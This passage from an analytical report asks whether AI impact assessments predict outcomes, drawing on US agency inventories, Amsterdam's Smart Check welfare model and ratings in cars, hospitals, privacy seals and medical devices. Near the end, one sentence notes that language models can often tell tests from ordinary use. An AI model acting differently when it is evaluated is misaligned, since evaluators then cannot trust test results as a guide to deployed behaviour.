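| State | Retired one high-impact use, but gave no information about appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact, and had not met every requirement for its one deployed high-impact use |
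| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses, which were Microsoft Copilot products at a national laboratory |
| Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | Published no update |

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventories lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Agencies may have filled some of those gaps in April, so the figure probably describes the year before the deadline better than the months after it. MeriTalk reported before the deadline that none of the FBI's nine high-impact uses had a completed impact assessment. The problem is also older than this memorandum. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) cites a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40% of the actions that earlier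 federal AI rules required.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published its update in July, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). By then it had filled in most of the safeguard fields for its more than 50 high-impact uses. Nobody outside the department can tell from the inventory whether DHS finished the work on time and published late, or spent three months using tools that it should have switched off.

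### What a completed field can prove

A completed field in an assessment shows that an official reported taking a step, but not whether the official did it well or whether it improved the system.

Mobile Fortify is an app that lets immigration officers photograph a person's face and check it against government databases. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began using it in May 2025. FedScoop reported that officers were still using it in January 2026 without a finished impact assessment. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that by the middle of the year, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had answered the question about monitoring in its AI inventory with "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established", but gave no results and no error rate. ICE also stated that it does not test or evaluate the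 matching models, which another part of DHS operates. The answer about monitoring may well be true, but it doesn't show how often the app misidentifies people.

Audits can also miss whether a system is accurate. In February, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed DHS's AI inventory and found that it contained the required information. According to EconoTimes, the GAO did not establish whether the systems were accurate. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) is more critical, arguing that DHS and ICE have not met even the administration's minimal standards for transparency.

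Some systems never reach the inventory. Lawfare cites records from a lawsuit showing that ICE ran about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory listed 23. The Small Business Administration (SBA) did not publish its first inventory until March 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and its officials could not determine why there had been none before. Counting completed fields is therefore likely to overrate an agency that leaves out its most troublesome systems.

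To learn whether the assessments helped, researchers would need to know what each test found, what the agency changed because of it and how often the system was wrong afterwards. The agencies may not have all of this information. FedScoop reported that officials at four of them, including DHS and the VA, told GAO that their policies did not require them to collect lessons from AI purchases.

### Reclassified systems

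An agency facing a deadline can avoid the extra work that comes with a high-impact label by deciding that the label was wrong. Brookings matched more than 1,000 AI uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had flagged as risky in 2024, 175 kept a high-impact label and 32 (about 15%) lost it. Eight others gained the label for the first time. In more than half of the downgrades, the agency said the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision.

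Some of these changes look like sensible corrections. A general office assistant such as Copilot is unlikely to determine anyone's benefits, and listing it as high-impact takes reviewers' time away from systems that might. The definition's wording also changed between the two inventories, so an agency could have downgraded a system by applying the new wording correctly. DHS also raised an airport screening tool to high-impact.

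Other changes are harder to defend. DHS downgraded an identity-checking tool for travellers without giving a reason and deleted the safeguard information it had published. ICE moved a licence-plate reader back to "pilot" status, which exempts small, short trials from the minimum practices, although the tool had been operational since September 2025. ICE also deleted the tool's safeguard fields, though all of them had been marked "in-progress".

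The Small Business Administration (SBA) is piloting a model that looks for fraud in pandemic loans, but the pilot was missing from the agency's inventory. The SBA's inspector general considered this a high-impact use, but managers disagreed, even though the model could flag a loan as fraudulent. The SBA later agreed to develop a better way of identifying high-impact uses, according to *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026).

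Most of these disputes concern how much a human decision depends on the AI. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) argues that DHS relies on a fallacy when it cites human review to keep tools out of the stricter class. The computer scientist Sorelle Friedler says in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that it can be very hard to tell whether AI is a principal basis for a decision, and much easier to tell whether it is part of the process. A rule based on whether AI is part of the process would be simpler to apply, but it would also cover many tools that hardly affect the decision.

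An agency could settle the question with a small experiment in which officers decide 200 cases without the AI's output, then see the output and decide again. The agency would have a good argument for the lower class if they changed their minds in three cases, but if they did so in 60, it would be hard to argue that the AI was only advisory. None of the published justifications seems to rest on this kind of evidence.

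DHS has since given itself another way to avoid the rules. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that a directive that took effect in September lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses. A waiver must still be consistent with the law and government-wide policy, but it needs no independent review and has no expiry date.

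The most interesting entries may be those for systems that agencies gave up. ICE retired its "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated people from one to five on how likely they were to abscond while waiting for an immigration decision. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that the score hadn't helped ICE in the way the agency intended. If an assessment showed that, other agencies considering similar scores would benefit from reading it.

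### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

Amsterdam has published far more about one abandoned system than any US agency has about its own. The city investigates some welfare applications before deciding on them, and it wanted a model to choose which ones. While the model was still in development, the city said it aimed to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of investigations, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than its caseworkers.

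The fullest account is *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them the totals. The city could not exactly reproduce all of its own earlier results, so small differences in the figures mean little.

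Smart Check scored each application on 15 pieces of information, including income, assets, housing and earlier benefits. The model was an explainable boosting machine, which lets staff see how much each piece raised or lowered the score. It did not use gender or ethnic background directly, though its designers knew that other information could act as a stand-in for them. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home.

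*Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the system in the Algorithm Register, lists a data protection impact assessment, a human rights assessment and an AI impact assessment. One employee would check whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second would investigate and a third would make the final decision. The staff would also get training and instructions to discourage them from trusting the model too much.

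### The bias found before the pilot

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch nationality were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch people, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers.

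How unfair it looked depended on the measure. Lighthouse Reports give these figures for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants whom it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those it flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

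Non-Dutch applicants do worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the fourth. The city chose to equalise the second because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It could not have equalised all four, because the figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data deserved investigation, compared with 47% of the Dutch applicants. When groups differ like that, closing the gap on one measure opens a gap on another. Those percentages depend on human judgements that the city admitted were subjective.

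To correct the bias, the city retrained the model with different weights on its past cases. It gave more weight to non-Western applicants who had done nothing wrong and less to those whose applications had deserved investigation, and did the reverse for Western applicants. Afterwards, the share of wrong flags was almost the same for both groups. However, full-time parents had already been more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and the retraining widened that gap.

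### What happened with real applicants

In the summer of 2023 the city piloted the corrected model on all incoming applications, this time with real consequences. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, while the city's register entry lists April to July.

The system showed new biases. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch applicants, the reverse of the original problem. The city also investigated more people, but the share of investigations that found something was almost the same as when caseworkers chose the cases. In late November 2023, the city announced that it would shelve the system.

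The training data was probably one cause. More than half of its past cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people on welfare. Suppose a model flags 70% of applications that deserve investigation and 30% of those that do not. If 500 of 1,000 applications deserve it, the model makes 350 correct flags and 150 wrong ones, so 70% of its flags are correct. If only 70 deserve it, the model makes 49 correct flags and 279 wrong ones, so only about 15% are correct.

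Lighthouse Reports concluded that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it, but found the reversal of the bias harder to explain. Chance may have played a part, because a few months of applications produce a limited number of errors. For example, if the model wrongly flagged 100 of 1,000 men and 122 of 1,000 women, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 12% of the time. The repair would also have looked more successful than it was if the city had checked it on the same applications that revealed the original bias.

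### Did the assessment fail?

Critics can reasonably say the assessment failed to predict what happened. Amsterdam followed emerging best practice and spent much time and money, according to an MIT Technology Review investigation that the Rainforest Journalism Fund reproduces. Before the pilot, the city stated in its register entry that the model treated most groups more equally than the existing process did and identified suspicious applications better than staff. The pilot results contradicted the claim about identifying suspicious applications and gave good reason to doubt the claim about equal treatment. Another city that had read only the assessments might have bought the system with confidence.

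Defenders can answer that the pilot was part of the assessment. Amsterdam first tried Smart Check without consequences for applicants, then with consequences for a few months, and compared the results with aims it had already written down. The city stopped when the model missed those aims. Without these stages, it might have used Smart Check on every applicant for years.

The defenders are right about how the city managed the project, but their argument doesn't show that the earlier tests were reliable. Those tests found a real bias, which was valuable, but the result after the repair poorly predicted what happened in the pilot. The pilot also put some applicants through stressful investigations for no good reason. And because the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, the city had no current human results to compare with the model's. It could have sent a random half of the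 applications to caseworkers instead.

Stopping the model did not make the process fair either, because caseworkers had also wrongly investigated women more often than men. The register entry, which the city last changed in September 2025, marks the system as out of use but still lists the benefits the city expected, so someone who read only the entry would get the wrong idea of how the pilot went.

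### What Rotterdam did not check

Rotterdam used a model to score people on welfare for fraud risk, and told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. France's social security agency also confirmed that it had never audited its own model for bias.

In Rotterdam, people with limited Dutch received higher risk scores, and seeming shy to a social worker could also worsen a person's score, according to Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023). Those affected did not know whether the city had marked them as suspicious, or why, but they could face intrusive investigations and lose their benefits. van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, write that migrant mothers in deprived areas were disproportionately affected. They argue that the city could have identified these biases before using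 the model by examining its categories and the history of Dutch welfare behind them.

That seems right, even allowing for hindsight. Anyone who read the list of inputs could have asked what a social worker's impression of shyness had to do with fraud. Comparing flag rates by group, as in the first row of Amsterdam's table, would have taken little time once the model existed. Without knowing who had committed fraud, the city could also have changed only the answer about language in 1,000 old records and scored them again. If the number of flags had risen from 100 to 180, it would have known that limited Dutch alone was causing people to be flagged.

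An assessment would have been less useful for determining how many flagged people had done something wrong, because that depends on investigations and the quality of the labels. Finding the bias would not have guaranteed that it could be fixed either, as Amsterdam discovered. But Rotterdam would at least have had to decide openly whether to go ahead with the system.

Courts sometimes catch problems that assessors miss. In 2020 the District Court of The Hague found that SyRI, another Dutch system for detecting possible welfare fraud, was unlawful under the human right to respect for private life. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, mentions the case and notes that there are few independent evaluations of AI that public bodies actually use. Amsterdam and Rotterdam are therefore not enough to show how often careful assessment prevents harm, and the two cities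 differ in more than their testing.

### Canada's published assessments

Canada should offer a larger sample, since federal departments have had to publish their impact assessments since 2019. Few did at first. Research Money cited a newspaper report that the only assessment submitted by then had come from the Treasury Board, which runs the scheme. The World Privacy Forum reported 22 by August 2024, nearly half of them from the immigration department.

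Nobody appears to have published a count of the systems that departments changed or abandoned because of an assessment. The government does measure compliance. IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), the immigration department's answer to a parliamentary question, reports that the department got a perfect score on the questions about the directive in the government's own management review. The score is evidence that the department did its assessments, but not that any of them improved a visa decision.

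Benoit Deshaies, the official in charge of the tool, told the World Privacy Forum that the assessments had improved over five years, especially where lawyers and subject specialists worked on them with technical staff. He also acknowledged that their quality varied.

The assessments have so far most clearly benefited outsiders. They are immigration lawyer William Tao's main public source of information about the systems that affect his clients. One assessment came with an analysis by gender and age, of a kind the department had rarely released before. Lawyers learned from it that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affect how the department sorts applicants. Knowing this can help a lawyer prepare a better application or ask more precise questions about a refusal, even if the department never changes the system.

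A newer source covers many more systems but has no better information on their results. In November 2025 the government released a register of 409 AI systems in 42 departments and agencies. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found that 86% of them were for internal use. Many may therefore never have needed an impact assessment, so it would be unfair to compare the 409 systems with the 22 assessments. The paper also found that the register describes the technology but obscures how much discretion staff have, what training they need and how they deal with uncertain results. In Amsterdam, the city learned that its system did not help only after watching staff work with the model.

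Researchers could still get some of the missing evidence from Canada, where departments must update a published assessment when the system changes. By comparing saved versions, researchers could see which risks a department had added and which safeguards it had dropped. They would have to ask the departments about projects that ended before anything was published.

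## Do older ratings and certificates predict outcomes in other fields?

Most AI labels, certificates and impact assessments are less than ten years old, so there has been little time to compare their results with later outcomes. Similar instruments have existed for much longer in other fields, and researchers have checked some of them against injuries, deaths, spam and recalls. Their findings show how often sensible-sounding ratings predict outcomes and what tends to go wrong when they don't, although they can't establish whether a particular AI assessment works.

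### Crash-test stars

Euro NCAP, a European programme that began in 1996, crash-tests new cars in a laboratory and awards stars for how well they protect the people inside. In the early tests, a car could earn up to 16 points for a frontal collision and 18 for a side collision, and it gained a star for roughly every eight points.

Lie and Tingvall (2002), in *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?*, compared cars' star ratings with Swedish police reports of two-car crashes from January 1994 to March 2000. Because some crashes are much more violent than others, they compared each rated car with the other car in the same crash. They counted the crashes in which the rated car's driver died or was severely injured, and divided by the number in which the other driver was. A ratio below 1 means the rated car protected its driver better than the cars it collided with.

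| Rated car | Crashes | Rated car's driver severely hurt or killed | Other driver severely hurt or killed | Ratio | Ratio adjusted for weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rating | 1,227 | 754 | 816 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Two stars | 226 | 135 | 146 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Three stars | 267 | 127 | 208 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Four stars | 59 | 31 | 48 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

The adjustment matters because a heavy car hits the other car harder, which makes the heavy car look safer by comparison. After the adjustment, cars with three or four stars were still about 30% safer than those with two stars or none.

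A follow-up paper, *Comparison of Euro NCAP test results with Folksam car model safety ratings* (Lie, Kullgren and Tingvall, 2005), found that the risk of a severe or fatal injury fell by 12% per Euro NCAP star, and the risk of death or long-term disability by 7%. The stars did not predict minor injuries or the risk of injury in general, partly because the tests did not cover minor neck injuries, some of which cause lasting harm.

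The main weakness of the 2002 study is its size. With 59 crashes, the unadjusted ratio for four-star cars could plausibly be from about 0.47 to 0.89, a range too wide to show whether a fourth star added protection. The study also shows only that the stars predict outcomes for groups of cars. Lie and Tingvall warn that they do not predict how an individual model will perform, and that manufacturers who care about safety may do well both in the laboratory and on the road. A car designed only to pass the test might not do well on the road.

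### Hospital accreditation

US hospitals that want payment from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, need either accreditation by an approved private organisation or a review by a state agency. About three-quarters pay for accreditation, mostly from the Joint Commission, which now also certifies hospitals' use of AI.

Lam, Figueroa and colleagues (2018), in *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals*, compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies had reviewed. They used 4.2 million Medicare admissions from 2014 for 15 medical conditions and six kinds of surgery, and adjusted for differences between the patients and between the hospitals:

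| | Accredited | State-reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Died within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Died within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmitted within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmitted within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

The paper's conclusion that accreditation is not associated with lower mortality is slightly too strong. The 95% interval for the difference in medical deaths runs from 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points, which excludes zero. The result missed the threshold for statistical significance because the researchers had made it stricter than usual to account for four comparisons. If it is real, a difference of 0.4 points would be a worthwhile reduction, equal to one fewer death for every 250 patients.

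A bigger limitation is that inspectors had visited both groups, so the study compares two kinds of inspection and cannot show what would happen without any. The two groups of hospitals also differed a great deal, and statistical adjustment may not fully make up for that. About 93% of the state-reviewed hospitals had fewer than 100 beds, compared with 36% of the accredited ones. Lam and colleagues point out that hospitals with more money are probably more likely to seek accreditation, which should have made accreditation look better than it is.

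Defenders of accreditation can cite a larger literature. Pellegrini (2019) counts 170 published articles with a statistical analysis, 135 of which (79%) favoured accreditation or certification, and argues that studies should measure the outcomes that accreditation is designed to improve. That approach is fair to accreditors, but patients mostly want to know whether they will get better. Counting articles also gives weak studies as much weight as strong ones. *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures* (Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues, 2011), for example, examined whether hospitals followed recommended procedures, and most of the researchers worked for the Joint Commission.

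The systematic review *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* found 24 studies of patients' outcomes, of which 15 reported a benefit and none reported overall harm. The favourable comparisons of death rates came from only two schemes, one American and one Danish. Some of these comparisons were between hospitals that met most of the standards and hospitals that met fewer. Detailed results may therefore predict outcomes better than a certificate, which does not show by how much a hospital passed.

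A hospital's choice of accreditor seems to matter little. Lam and colleagues found no consistent advantage for hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission over those accredited by its competitors. In 2026, *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* compared the Joint Commission with one competitor, DNV, on 24 outcomes and found a significant difference in one, which is about the number expected by chance alone.

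Hospitals may also perform unusually well during inspections. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) examined Medicare admissions at 1,984 hospitals in the weeks around surprise visits by the Joint Commission. According to Lam and colleagues' summary, death rates were lower among patients admitted during the week of the visit, then returned to their earlier level. Staff apparently worked differently while the inspectors were there.

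### Privacy seals and adverse selection

TRUSTe sold privacy seals that websites could display next to their registration forms. In 1999 the US Federal Trade Commission endorsed private schemes of this kind as an alternative to regulation. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) checked about half a million popular websites against data from the company SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a fresh email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and looked for spyware.

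| | Websites | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 (5.4%) |
| Without one | 528,457 | 13,148 (2.5%) |

A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should therefore have trusted it less if it had the seal. Edelman still found a negative link when he compared only sites with downloads or email forms. This comparison helps test whether the gap arose because TRUSTe's customers ran complicated sites, which can fail more of SiteAdvisor's tests.

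Edelman explains the result by adverse selection, in which the people or companies most eager to join a scheme are those its operators least want. Visitors can't easily tell honest sites from dishonest ones, and a seal makes them more willing to register. A well-known shop gains little from a seal because people already trust it, but an operator who plans to sell visitors' email addresses may gain a lot and so has more reason to apply. Careful checks would keep such operators out, but they cost money, and Edelman (2006) notes that certifiers are paid for each certificate they issue and get nothing for rejecting an applicant.

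If dishonest sites are more likely to apply for a seal, sites with the seal can be dishonest more often than sites without it, even when the certifier catches many dishonest applicants. Suppose that 300 of 10,000 sites are dishonest, and that 10% of the dishonest sites apply but only 2% of the honest ones do. The certifier receives 30 dishonest applications and 194 honest ones. It approves all the honest applicants and rejects half the dishonest ones. Of the 209 sites with a seal, 15 (7.2%) are dishonest, compared with 285 of the other 9,791 (2.9%). The certifier would have to reject more than 80% of the dishonest applicants before sites with a seal were less likely to be dishonest than sites without one.

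A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy sites.

Edelman suggests that a useless seal can survive if some people are slow to learn to ignore it, because bad sites that join later benefit from the reputation of the good sites that joined early. The membership lists fit this explanation. None of the 28 members in January 1998 counted as untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. But Edelman judged the earlier members by their later behaviour, so the trend is less certain than the overall gap.

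TRUSTe (2006) disputed the study, replying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. These claims and Edelman's finding could both be true, since a site can improve its privacy policy and still be worse than average. A stronger objection is that SiteAdvisor measured things TRUSTe had never promised. For example, TRUSTe's rules did not limit how many emails a site could send. Edelman answers that visitors read the seal as a general sign of good behaviour. That is plausible, but the 5.4% does not measure the share of members that broke TRUSTe's rules. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

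A stricter competitor, BBBOnLine, did better, with 3 untrustworthy sites among 287 (1.0%). Three sites are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the advantage did not hold when Edelman compared only the more complicated sites. BBBOnLine evaluated applicants in detail, built up a backlog and later closed its privacy scheme to new applicants.

Adverse selection is mainly a danger for voluntary schemes, which include most AI labels. It should affect the CE marking less, because every provider of a high-risk system will need one. Voluntary labels can also attract careful companies, and whether careful or careless companies are the majority probably depends on how hard it is for a careless company to get the label.

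### Environmental forecasts

Environmental impact assessments contain forecasts of a project's effects on water, wildlife and neighbours, so researchers can go back later and measure what happened.

Australia's first national audit of forecasts in impact assessments, from 1991, covered only forecasts precise enough to test, so it can't show how reliable the assessments were as a whole. The tested forecasts were 44% accurate on average, where 100% would be a perfect match, with a standard error of five percentage points. Average accuracy was 33% when the impact turned out worse than forecast and 53% when it did not. This gap may partly reflect a tendency to miss the most serious harm, but some of it is automatic because forecasts that were exactly right fall into the 53% group.

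A British audit, *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, got a more encouraging result. It rated 383 of 865 predictions from 28 projects "accurate" or "nearly accurate". That is 79% of the 488 predictions it could check, but only 44% of the total. It could not check the other 377 because they were too vague, lacked data or concerned effects that depended on time. The audit found only six unpredicted impacts.

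The two audits differ mostly in how they define success. A forecast of "some increase in noise" is much easier to get nearly right than a forecast of a five-decibel increase. Similarly, in an AI impact assessment, "a few patients may be missed" would fit almost any outcome. The hospital could learn something from "the software will miss fewer than 60 of 200 deteriorating patients a year", because that forecast could turn out to be wrong.

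Few people go back to check whether the predictions in environmental impact assessments were right. *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, from EIANZ, a professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, mentions only a handful of studies that have tried. According to The Canberra Times' *Regulator failing to monitor environmental laws*, Australia's auditor-general found that the environment department had approved around 1,000 projects with conditions but could not know how well its actions were protecting the places concerned.

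### Medical devices on two continents

Until recently a company with a new heart valve or hip implant could often sell it in Europe well before the United States. Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, followed 309 heart, bone and nerve devices that received the CE marking between 2005 and 2010, and searched for safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016:

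| First approval | Devices | With a safety alert or recall |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 232 | 62 (27%) |
| United States | 77 | 11 (14%) |

Devices approved first in the EU had an estimated 2.9 times the rate of alerts and recalls (95% interval 1.4 to 6.2), after adjustment for device type, company size and other differences.

The study can't establish whether the US and European systems differ in how well they spot bad devices. The obvious explanation for the difference in safety alerts is that the US demanded better evidence. TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts* reports that, for devices on the strictest US route, American approval came a median of 36.3 months after European approval, compared with one month for 510(k) devices. But companies choose where to apply first, and they may take their least proven designs to the quicker regulator.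 A device that ran into trouble in Europe might also never reach the US, and 103 of the 232 had not.

The sample is also weak, because the EU had no public register of approved devices. The researchers had to find devices through press releases and company announcements, which probably favoured products that companies wanted to publicise. Trial results were often missing too, because companies had published the main trial for only 37 of the 75 most innovative devices. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* reports that when a researcher asked one notified body for clinical data, it replied that it worked on the manufacturer's behalf and that the data were commercially sensitive.

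The 27% figure comes from the system in place before the EU tightened its device rules in 2017. It is still useful for AI because the old system, like the EU's rules for AI, relied on notified bodies and the CE marking. Devices approved under different systems can carry quite different risks for buyers.

### What the better schemes have in common

Some of these differences may explain why the crash-test stars did so much better than TRUSTe's seal:

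| | Does the test resemble use? | Does anyone record outcomes? | Do outcomes change the scheme? | Who pays the assessor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash-test stars | Yes, for common kinds of serious crash | Yes, police and insurers | Yes, the tests have become broader | Mainly governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups, though manufacturers can pay for tests |
| Hospital accreditation | Partly, since inspectors visit working hospitals but look mostly at staffing, policies and procedures | Yes, in Medicare records | Unclear | The hospital |
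| TRUSTe's seal | Hardly, since sites mostly described their own practices | Only complaints | No | The website |
| Environmental assessment | There is no test, only a forecast | Seldom | Seldom | Usually the developer |
| Medical devices | Sometimes, in clinical trials | Partly, through alerts and recalls | Slowly, as in the EU's 2017 reform | The manufacturer in the EU, and taxes and company fees in the US |

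Recording outcomes is probably the most useful of the four, because the others are hard to improve without it. Insurers had kept track of who was still disabled, so Swedish researchers could tell Euro NCAP that its star ratings did not account for neck injuries. The programme has since added a whiplash test, and later Swedish research found that the test's scores predicted lasting injuries. TRUSTe also had some evidence but made little use of it. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onward and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

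Fees from assessed companies seem to matter less than critics often suppose. TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year and BBBOnLine up to $7,000, so the fee can't explain why one examined its applicants more closely. Such a fee is a reason to look for other safeguards, such as published refusals, but it doesn't prove that the result is worthless. These conclusions are only reasonable guesses, because they rest on five cases that differ in many other ways.

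AI assessments have more in common with the weaker schemes. Providers pay for most certificates, and management-system audits, like hospital accreditation, look at procedures. Few outcome records exist outside banking. Some AI tests resemble actual use, especially silent trials and supervised pilots, but hospitals and cities run those for their own decisions, and the results are rarely included in a rating that other buyers can see.

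### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

The part of a car that absorbs a crash stays the same for years, even if the car's software changes, so Lie and Tingvall could combine six years of accidents and still have a result that applied to cars on the road. The software that warns nurses of deteriorating patients might go through several versions in that time.

Cars also fail in fewer ways than AI systems. Frontal and side collisions cause much of the serious harm to occupants, and the physics is the same in every country. A sepsis model is used with different patients, laboratories and staff in each hospital, and a general chatbot may be asked about chest pain and then about a tenancy agreement, so no short series of tests can cover the conditions in which either is used. A car body also can't detect a crash test, whereas hospital staff notice inspectors and language models can often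 distinguish tests from ordinary use.

AI is easier to study than road accidents in one respect, though, because different products can be tested on the same past cases. A hospital can run last year's records through two products and count the deteriorating patients that only one of them flagged. This is close to what Lie and Tingvall did with pairs of cars, and it controls for how sick the patients were. Suppose 20 hospitals each did this with a different pair of products, one rated higher than the other. If the ratings were worthless, the higher-rated product would flag more of the deteriorating patients at about 10 hospitals, and there would be only about a 2% chance of it doing so at 15 or more.
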